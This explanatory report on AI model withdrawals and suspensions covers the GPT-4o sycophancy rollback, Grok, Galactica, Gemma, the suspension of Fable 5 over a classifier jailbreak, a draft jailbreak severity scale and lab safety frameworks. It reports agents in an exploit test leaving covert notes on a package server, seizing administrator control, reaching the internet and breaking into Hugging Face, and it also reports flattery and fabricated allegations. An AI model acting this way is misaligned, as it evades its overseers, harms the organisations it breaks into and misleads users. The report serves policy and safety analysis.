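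Free users waited much longer. Li reported in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that the feature had started working on some free accounts a few weeks after the stable launch of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which dates it to about February 2025.

Hassabis may have underestimated the work because fixing each of the two faults risked a different problem. Making the model less cautious could bring back the violent and sexual pictures that Google had tuned it to avoid, and removing the push for variety could bring back pictures of only one kind of person. Google may also have decided that Imagen 2 wasn't worth repairing when its successor was on the way.

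### GPT-4o: going back a version

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

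ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With so many people relying on it, OpenAI might have hesitated to remove the update, as O'Brien and colleagues feared, but users would still have a model after the update was removed.

Its second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what probably went wrong. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also made other changes, each of which looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

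OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. But the A/B test relied on much the same evidence as the training. If people tend to approve of answers that flatter them, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a test that measures approval. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, but OpenAI had no test for it before release. The safety tests that could stop a launch focused on what malicious users might do.

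Some of the expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the metrics were favourable, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and to try some updates on volunteers first. Willison had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as "relatively thin", but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) he likened the second to a good postmortem of an outage.

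The speed of this reversal says little about how long a repair would have taken. OpenAI did not have to show that it had cured the flattery before ChatGPT went back to normal, because the earlier version had already been in use. It was still testing fixes after the rollback. (OpenAI's removal and return of GPT-4o in August 2025 was a different matter, in which customers objected to losing the model.)

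### Grok: a feature blocked country by country

Grok is built into X, the social network that belongs to the same group as xAI. Around the start of 2026, users were asking it to turn photos of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which then spread on X. On 9 January the company limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then misuse the tool, but paying users could still do so.

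Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. On 14 January X tightened its limits, announcing that Grok on X would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing its measures, but kept the option of blocking Grok again.

Users in both countries lost access to all of Grok because of its image editing. A government can have internet providers block a website, but only the developer can switch off a single feature within it. The blocks still gave the two governments leverage to seek better safeguards, and X had strengthened its limits before either government restored access.

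### Galactica and Gemma: no repaired version

Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica on 15 November 2022 and closed it two days later. The model wrote convincing scientific articles containing invented facts and references. Meta left the weights available to researchers but never brought the demonstration back.

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later, on 30 November, and kept it online even though it also made things up. One difference was that Meta had raised expectations by presenting Galactica as a tool for scientific knowledge, where a false reference defeats the purpose, while OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview. Meta also had no quick fix, because inventing facts was a general weakness of language models at the time, and few users depended on the Galactica demonstration.

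Google's removal of Gemma in 2025 also started with invented facts. Gemma's weights are open, and Google additionally offered the model in AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, accused the model of fabricating rape allegations against her, with links to news articles that did not exist. She published a letter to Google on Friday 31 October. Google announced only hours later that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, but was vague about why, according to Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*. (The case is sometimes dated to November because most of the press coverage appeared on Monday 3 November.)

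Google said it had never meant Gemma for consumers with factual questions, and it kept the model available to developers through its API, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). It had closed the page where the public was most likely to encounter the fault, but had not repaired the model. Three weeks later, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote again, complaining that the company had failed to respond meaningfully, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

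### How far do these cases carry over to security?

Developers usually withdrew only the part that was causing trouble. OpenAI closed ChatGPT in one country and later reversed one update. Google stopped generating one kind of picture, then removed one model from one website. Before Fable 5, the only developer here to take a whole, widely used service offline worldwide was OpenAI, which did so for days at most after the ChatGPT leak. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 was unusual in being both worldwide and longer than two weeks.

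How long users waited depended more on what the developer had to build than on how serious the fault was. Restoring an old version took a day, adding new notices and forms took four weeks, and replacing an image model took six months. Anthropic's two and a half weeks for a new classifier fits this pattern, since a developer can train a classifier without retraining the main model. With so few cases, the pattern could be a coincidence, and negotiations with governments also affected the timing. Still, the work required seems a better basis for an estimate than an executive's early optimism. The image model took six months rather than the few weeks Hassabis had predicted, and Fable 5 also came back later than an Anthropic executive had predicted.

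Returning to an earlier version is less useful when the weakness comes with the new model's abilities. ChatGPT users lost little when OpenAI removed an update that was a few days old. Fable 5's customers could also switch to an older Claude model, but they lost the better performance they had chosen Fable 5 for. Switching back may not help at all if the same jailbreak works on the older model, though an attacker would gain less from it.

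The faults also differ in how easily outsiders can check a repair. Anyone with access to Gemini could ask for a picture of a historical scene and see whether the result was absurd. Google published no test results when the feature returned, but users could quickly find out if it had failed. A fix for a jailbreak is harder to check. Testing it takes skill, and publishing a successful method helps attackers. A failed attempt to break the model proves little, because someone else may succeed with different wording. Restoring a model after a jailbreak therefore calls for more evidence than Google gave the public in 2024.

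The ChatGPT leak is the closest of the earlier cases to a security incident, and OpenAI handled it well. But the leak came from an ordinary software bug, which engineers could fix by correcting the code. When a cleverly worded request gets past a model's safeguards, there is no equivalent line of code to correct. A new classifier makes a known method harder to use, perhaps much harder, but doesn't rule out other methods. OpenAI also searched its logs for people already affected, and developers can do something similar after a jailbreak by searching past requests for the same method to see whether anyone used it before the repair.

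The Italian case is the most useful precedent for dealing with a government. The authority acted first and investigated later, much as the US government did in June 2026. Within twelve days, though, it had published a numbered list of demands with a deadline for each, so OpenAI knew what to do and anyone could check its answers against them. Anthropic complained that the letter it received contained no specifics. A government could not publish such detailed demands about a jailbreak without revealing how it works, but it could give them to the company in private and publish the deadlines.

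All of these comparisons rely on cases that became public, and developers can fix many faults without anyone outside noticing. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the April 2025 update because it expected the changes to be subtle. If its staff had spotted the flattery during the rollout, they could have reversed the update the same day, and few users would have known about it. Features can also return quietly. Li learned that Gemini was generating images of people for free users again because users noticed that it worked.

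Security weaknesses are probably the most under-reported. Announcing one may attract attackers, and a company can often respond by tightening a classifier while the model stays online, so customers see only a few more refusals. The table's few security cases therefore don't mean that such weaknesses are rare. The recorded repair times are probably longer than is typical, because faults that developers fixed within hours are the least likely to have left a public record.

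## When does a security finding justify taking a model offline?

A security finding justifies taking a model offline if the harm attackers would do with it before it is repaired outweighs the harm its withdrawal would do to everyone else. Harm that attackers could do just as easily with other tools doesn't count, because taking the model offline wouldn't prevent it. If Anthropic's account of the finding that preceded the suspension of Claude Fable 5 is right, that finding didn't meet this test. The US government may have had other evidence, and may also have used a stricter test under which a dangerous capability is reason enough to act even if other models have it.

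### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon's researchers reported a bypass that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. This description comes from Anthropic, which spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and the government.

Anthropic also tested whether weaker models could do the same. It names three that could identify the same vulnerabilities: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Those three could also produce the demonstration, as could every other model Anthropic tested (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7). Haiku is the small, cheap line of Claude models, so the demonstration can't have required much skill. An order addressed to Anthropic also could not restrict access to Kimi.

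No outside body appears to have published a replication. According to Anthropic, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That finding is about how hard the safeguards are to break, not whether weaker models can produce the same output that Fable 5 did when they broke. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the government's order, asserts that the same technique works on GPT-5.5 but describes no test. It also quotes a researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought that Amazon's team had asked the model what "normal defenders would ask AI". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* names Katie Moussouris as someone who had reviewed parts of the report. She may be the researcher R Street quotes, so the two accounts may not be independent. They support Anthropic's claim that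 the requests were ordinary, but not its model-by-model comparison.

Even if every result is correct, the comparison is open to doubt. Anthropic doesn't say how much help the weaker models got, and finding a flaw somewhere in a million lines of code is much harder than recognising it in a file a tester has already picked out. Anthropic had also described the vulnerabilities as previously known, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

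The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, and someone else might use the same bypass to ask for something worse. Anthropic responds that the technique gave access to one borderline behaviour and to none of the abilities unique to its Mythos models. Independently testing that claim would be more useful than repeating the demonstration.

### The safety margin

How much a bypass matters depends partly on what the developer chose to block. Anthropic published a four-category list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block.

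| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, spreading malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
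| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, because otherwise its classifiers would miss harmful requests that an attacker had slightly disguised. This safety margin overlaps considerably with the low-risk category, and Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who only just gets past the classifiers gets through with requests that Anthropic would have liked to allow.

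Anthropic calls that a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak might get the model to write exploits for one kind of flaw but not to hide the traces of the break-in. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity, because most attacks require several different behaviours from the model. A universal jailbreak unlocks all of these behaviours with the same prompt.

The safety margin also affects legitimate users. The Resilient Cyber writer was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks when a classifier handed the conversation to Opus 4.8. Outside evaluators have begun to measure this kind of disruption alongside the safety benefit. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a developer can't get a good score by blocking everything.

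The Amazon finding fits the safety margin only partly. If many other models can find the vulnerabilities, finding them belongs under low-risk dual use. But Anthropic's list puts exploit development under high-risk dual use, and the company writes that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Code that demonstrates one known, minor flaw is far from a weapon, and Anthropic calls all of the behaviour routine defensive work. Still, the demonstration is close to something that Anthropic, by its own list, means to block. Anthropic published the list after Fable 5 returned, so officials could not have consulted it on 12 June.

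### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic is drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a level. The table applies the criteria to the Amazon finding, using the published facts, and to an invented severe case in which someone posts a prompt online that makes a frontier model break into fully updated corporate networks.

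| Criterion | Amazon finding | Invented severe case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right | Highest: the model finds and exploits flaws that no other tool can find |
| Breadth: on how many targets and tasks does it work? | Low but above zero: several vulnerabilities, mostly one kind of task | Highest: any common software, every stage of an attack |
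| Ease of weaponization: how much work separates the technique from a working attack? | Unclear: the questions seem to have been simple, but a list of minor flaws is not an attack | Highest: one prompt, first try |
| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Zero if it stayed confidential, high if anyone could stumble on it | Highest: it is on a public forum |
| Result | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

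The Amazon finding gets CJS-0 because scoring stops when capability gain is zero, whatever the other criteria would have added. An assessor who gave it even one point for capability gain would have to count the other criteria too, and the result would depend heavily on discoverability. The draft gives no points to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and full points to one so easy to find that it is effectively public. If Amazon's researchers really did ask what any defender would ask, the finding fits both descriptions.

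Adding the scores can also rank a minor jailbreak above a dangerous one. Suppose that each criterion runs from 0 to 4. A widely known trick that helps attackers only slightly could score 1 for capability gain, 3 for breadth, and 4 each for ease and discoverability, a total of 12. A secret technique that turns the model into an expert attacker could score 4, 2, 2 and 0, a total of 8. The draft lets assessors raise the secret technique's level, for example if it produces a critical new vulnerability or if no repair is available soon, but they may never lower a level, so they can't correct the trick's high rating.

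Capability gain is measured against the tools that exist on the day of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, a jailbroken model that discovered Log4Shell would have given attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Today every scanner detects it, so a model that found it would add nothing. A jailbreak can also count as severe on the scale if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack takes, according to IT Brief New Zealand. To show that the gain is zero, a developer has to show that other tools do the job with about as little expertise, time and resources.

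### Problems with the scale

Anthropic's scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Security specialists have long used such scores, often with disappointing results. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone works no better than choosing at random. CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be in theory and leaves out whether anyone is exploiting it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies, and now uses a decision method that considers circumstances such as exploitation.

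Anthropic's four criteria also leave out whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, although Anthropic mentions active use in its example of the most severe class. That may be the most useful thing to know when deciding whether to suspend a model, and the developer can look for evidence of it in its own logs.

The article also objects that the criteria ignore what the model is connected to. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is a much smaller problem than the same jailbreak of a model that can change a company's production systems on its own. An alternative to full suspension would be to disconnect the model from powerful tools and leave the chat service running.

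Anthropic graded a jailbreak of its own model, which raises the question of who should do the scoring. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent body maintain the scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project and admits to a bias. Outside researchers have similar complaints about how developers handle individual reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, set the repair timetable themselves, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers before release.

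*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, November 2026) reports a later proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, for a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's first three. If all the large developers shared one scale, governments would at least not have to compare several incompatible ones, but the developers would still own it.

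### Added risk or mere presence?

Anyone who uses a severity scale that starts from capability gain is taking a side in a wider argument about when to restrict a model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards a government could use. Under an added-risk standard, it restricts a model that lets an adversary do materially more than other available tools allow. Under a capability-based standard, it restricts a model because it has a sensitive capability, no matter how many other models share it.

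Hoefer makes a serious case for each standard. Restricting something that is available everywhere hurts American companies and their allies, and a determined adversary will get it elsewhere. But nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may act too late.

The capability-based standard is also easier to apply, because officials need to test only one model. Under the added-risk standard, they must also know what else an attacker could currently use. Hoefer doubts that the agencies know this, and expects them to drift towards the broader, capability-based standard for that reason alone. The Frontier Model Forum's own reports acknowledge the difficulty. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline "an open question", and *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026)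 warns that what counts as an advanced capability today may become everyday defensive practice.

The answer can change completely depending on what the assessor compares the model with. An assessor could compare a jailbroken Fable 5 with ordinary security software, with rival models whose safeguards are working, or with rival models that have also been jailbroken. The last comparison makes almost any capability look available elsewhere. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reported how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. If assessors count what a jailbroken rival can do, the least careful developer sets the baseline for all the others, and each weakly protected release makes the next jailbreak look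 less serious.

That is a defect of the added-risk standard, but the capability-based standard has a worse one in a case like Fable 5's. If the dangerous capability was writing that demonstration, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.7 had it too. To apply the standard consistently, the government would have had to restrict most of the American models on Anthropic's list, but it restricted none of them. It may have believed that Fable 5 could do more than the report showed, or been more worried about who was using Mythos 5.

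Hoefer noted in June that CAISI was already testing models, but that no published standard connected its findings to restrictions. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported this weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies. A hacking test measures what a model can do, but under the added-risk standard, officials would still have to compare that with what other available tools can do.

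### The cost to defenders

On 14 June 2026, two days after the order, cybersecurity experts published an open letter asking the government to reconsider. One of the groups behind it was AI Village, which has run public events at the DEF CON hacker conference to find weaknesses in AI safeguards, including one with the US Department of Defense. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* accepts that governments may regulate AI companies and that determined attackers can jailbreak Fable 5. But it argues that such attackers can jailbreak every language model, so no government could consistently demand perfect resistance. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that month that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt.

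AI Village also argued that reading code and fixing its flaws is defence, not attack. Defenders need to do this work faster than before because the time between the report of a flaw and its exploitation keeps shrinking. Many independent and open-source developers rely on AI coding agents to keep up, and many of them are not US citizens. AI Village concluded that the government had made software less secure everywhere, including in the United States, by taking away two of the most powerful coding models. The researcher quoted by the R Street Institute called the order "an own goal" for the same reason.

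The argument is sound, but Anthropic's comparison weakens both it and the government's case. If Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, defenders could use Opus 4.8 during the suspension. They lost only what Fable 5 could do beyond Opus 4.8, and Fable 5's wide safety margin had already kept them from using it for much security work. Fable 5's users as a whole lost more than defenders did, because they lost its better performance on everything else.

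Mythos 5 is different, since Anthropic supplied it specifically for defence. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), reports that Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with the earlier Mythos Preview. The order did not name Mythos Preview, so partners who still had it lost only the improvement Mythos 5 offered over it. Finding a vulnerability also protects nobody until someone fixes it, so an interruption of two or three weeks may matter little to a maintainer who already has a long list of vulnerabilities to fix.

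Hoefer's point that a capability can't be "un-exported" weighs against these costs, but its force depends on what has spread. Nobody can recall published weights, whereas a jailbreak of a hosted model stops working when the developer blocks it or switches the model off. Attackers keep whatever they obtained before then, such as an exploit, a list of flaws, or enough answers to help train a model of their own. One working exploit may be enough to attack a hospital or a bank, so the loss can be serious, but it is limited to what the jailbreak produced.

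In September, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with open weights, which made its spread permanent. Fasano and colleagues found that the model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also published an assessment ranking GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

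GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. A jailbreak that unlocked exploit-building in Fable 5 would therefore have given attackers a large advantage in June and a much smaller one by October. This partly supports both sides. Keeping this capability scarce gave defenders a head start, as advocates of early restriction would expect, but it lasted only months. Suspending an American model also did not stop a Chinese developer from catching up.

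The capability-based standard therefore makes most sense before a developer publishes weights, because published weights can't be recalled. For a jailbreak of a hosted model, added risk is the better standard. The developer can switch the model off later if a new test shows that the jailbreak unlocks more than expected, and waiting a day for that test risks a day of misuse.

### The comparison in numbers

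The choice can be written as a comparison of daily amounts. Suspension is worth it if

*attacks × capability gain × damage > lost use + lost defence*

"Attacks" is the number of attacks per day that would use the jailbroken model. "Capability gain" is how much the model raises an attack's chance of success compared with the best other tool, and "damage" is the average harm from a successful attack. "Lost use" is what customers lose by falling back on a weaker model. "Lost defence" is the harm from vulnerabilities that defenders would have fixed with the suspended model but not with the fallback. The length of the repair multiplies both sides, so it doesn't affect the answer in this simple version.

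The figures in this example are invented. Suppose attackers would use the jailbreak in ten attacks a day. The attacks would succeed 6% of the time with the jailbroken model and 5% with the best alternative tool, so the capability gain is one percentage point. If each success does $2 million of damage, suspending the model avoids 10 × 0.01 × $2 million, or $0.2 million a day. Suspension costs customers $2 million a day and defenders $0.5 million, a total more than twelve times the damage it avoids.

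| Change to the starting figures | Harm avoided per day | Cost per day | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0.2 million | $2.5 million | Stay online |
| Twice as many attacks | $0.4 million | $2.5 million | Stay online |
| Half the lost use | $0.2 million | $1.5 million | Stay online |
| No lost defence | $0.2 million | $2.0 million | Stay online |
| No capability gain | Nothing | $2.5 million | Stay online |
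| Capability gain of 25 points | $5.0 million | $2.5 million | Suspend |

Whether suspension is justified depends on the capability gain, and the answer changes at 12.5 percentage points. The table's comparison is a little unfair because it multiplies the gain by 25 and the number of attacks by only two, and 125 attacks a day would also change the answer. But the parties disagreed about the capability gain, which could plausibly range from zero to very large. If it is zero, as Anthropic's tests suggest for the Amazon finding, suspension prevents no harm, regardless of how many people attack or how much damage they do.

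A government might reply that average damage doesn't reflect the attacks it fears most. Suppose that one successful attack in a hundred disables a power grid and costs $10 billion. Average damage then rises to about $102 million, and suspension avoids about $10 million in damage a day even with a gain of one point. This is the best numerical case for acting on a small gain, but it assumes that the jailbreak helps as much with an attack on a power grid as with an ordinary break-in. That is doubtful for a bypass that finds minor flaws.

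Officials may also have to decide before they know the gain. Using the earlier figures that exclude the power grid, suppose the gain is either 25 points or nothing. Suspension is then worth its cost only if the chance of a 25-point gain is above one half. The easiest way to find out is to run the same requests on weaker models, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's review of the whole report took two weeks, but a first comparison on a handful of vulnerabilities should take hours or days. Finding out what else the bypass unlocks is harder, and has to involve testers who try to get something worse out of the model.

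The formula compares suspension with doing nothing, but a developer usually has other options, such as blocking a broader range of requests until it has a proper fix. In the serious case in the table, leaving the model alone does $5 million of harm a day. Suppose a stopgap prevents 80% of that harm and costs users $0.4 million a day in false positives. The remaining harm and the false positives come to $1.4 million, less than the $2.5 million that suspension costs. But a stopgap only helps if it works against the particular bypass, and blocking more requests won't stop a prompt that makes a dangerous request look harmless to the classifier. If no stopgap works, suspension is the better choice in this example.

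## Who decides inside a lab, and what has it promised in advance?

At OpenAI the chief executive makes the final decision about a model, and the board of directors can reverse it. At Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei dealt with the government's demands of 12 June himself. Both companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do when they find them. The frameworks set detailed conditions for releasing a model but contain little about withdrawing one. They also don't fully predict what a company will do. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped some work that its framework didn't clearly cover and continued other work that the framework arguably did cover.

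### What the frameworks promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two levels of capability for each. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI is to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified what those safeguards should be.

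A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, and the board can reverse the decision. The company's leaders appoint the advisory group's members to one-year terms and may act without the group's advice, so it can't stop a decision by withholding that advice.

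The framework is much vaguer about models that are already public. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't specify what happens if they aren't. In an emergency, the group's chair works out an immediate response with the company's leaders, but this process applies to risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither the Amazon finding about Fable 5 nor the Hugging Face intrusion came anywhere near that threshold.

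OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with AI laws in California and the European Union. Its threshold is lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. If something such as a serious incident materially undermines the reasoning for a model covered by EU law, the company has to assess the risks again and update its report. This requirement is the closest OpenAI comes to a published trigger for withdrawing a model, but it does not require withdrawal.

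The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework also concentrate on the launch. Before general release, a governance body inside Google has to approve the argument that a model's remaining risks are acceptable, and the company can revise the safeguards afterwards. xAI's August 2025 framework more directly commits xAI to suspending a model. If keeping a system running would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe, xAI is to shut it down temporarily until it has a more targeted response. However, xAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and "catastrophe" sets a high bar.

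OpenAI's 2025 revision strengthened its earlier policy in some ways and weakened it in others. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to models misbehaving while a company uses them internally, the danger that mattered in July 2026. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI also gave less priority to safety drills, preferring continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. Such attempts can find weak safeguards, but they don't give staff practice in contacting the right people when one fails.

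The most criticised change in the new version lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI had previously promised not to release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Before relaxing its safeguards, it must confirm the facts, judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions would prevent a complete race to the bottom, but they still let the least careful developer influence how strict OpenAI's safeguards have to be.

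### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained a firmer promise. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't have adequate safeguards ready before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

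The 2025 version also covered released models. If Anthropic could not provide the required safeguards or adequate stopgaps, it had to withdraw the model and serve a less capable one until it could. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether the safeguards were good enough.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this system with version 3.0. The company now publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and has more flexibility in how it responds to a dangerous capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word.

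In February, Anthropic gave up its duty to pause development. Some people evidently wondered whether the new policy still allowed a pause. Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1, in April, that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, as it had been under version 3.0. The clarification gave the company no new power, since any company may stop its own work.

In return, outsiders got more access. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its mission, request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. The trust could use these powers to expose a bad decision, but not to order a model offline. Version 3.3, of 26 May, changed the rules on when Anthropic updates its account of a single model's risks between regular reports.

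The old pledge would probably not have made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June, because the company considered the jailbreak minor and its safeguards strong. Officials could still have argued under it that a bypassed safeguard no longer met the required standard, but version 3.3 had no such rule for them to cite.

Anthropic's most specific public plan for jailbreaks dates from October 2024 and is explicitly non-binding. Under the plan, the company would quickly retrain its classifiers and test them against a new jailbreak method. If it couldn't repair them at once, it could change the model's standing instructions to reinforce the safety rules, and staff would judge the difficult cases. Anthropic's actions in the two weeks after 12 June were close to this plan, except that the model was offline, and the plan doesn't include switching it off.

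### The alert of 27 June

The staff on call had to make OpenAI's first decision about its agents. An agent is a model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. In June, agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can write working exploits. They had no direct internet access but could fetch software packages through an internal server running Artifactory. Some tasks in training and in tests like this one were impossible as written, and agents had begun leaving notes for one another on that server to ask for files and share techniques.

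On 27 June a security tool detected someone scanning OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it, and removed the shared password the agents had exploited. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt server, and by 13 July they had broken into Hugging Face.

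OpenAI had already halted and restarted these tests once before the incident became public. It repaired the weaknesses it had found but didn't change the agents' behaviour, and the agents found another way through the same software. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't know at the time how much the notes mattered, which makes the decision to restart easier to understand but doesn't make it any safer. A developer that restores a public model after blocking one jailbreak runs a similar risk.

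The formal process seems to have played no part in these early decisions. The Safety Advisory Group advises on launches and on emergencies that threaten severe harm, while the people on call saw a test behaving oddly on an internal network. The chief executive's authority is of little use if nobody tells the chief executive about a problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the June alert, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym for good 23 days after that alert.

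### What OpenAI stopped, and in what order it restarted

A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the connection with Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped different kinds of work at different times, as the table shows. The dates come from OpenAI's publications, except the September pause, which the Associated Press reported.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | What it restarted |
| --- | --- | --- |
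| 5 July | The compromised package server and cyber tests | The tests, on 7 July |
| 20 July | ExploitGym, and outbound network access for research containers | No return of ExploitGym announced |
| Just after the incident | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet | Limited code execution "fairly quickly", then one workload at a time |
| 23 to 29 July | The research model behind most of the intrusion, and models derived from it | Nothing; OpenAI encrypted the model and locked it away |
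| July to August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | The training, after two weeks |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The run, under new security requirements |
| From 7 August | Work on the Astra model, and other cyber-related research, that fell short of a stricter security standard | Each workload once it met the standard |
| 25 September | Training of the latest models | No date announced |

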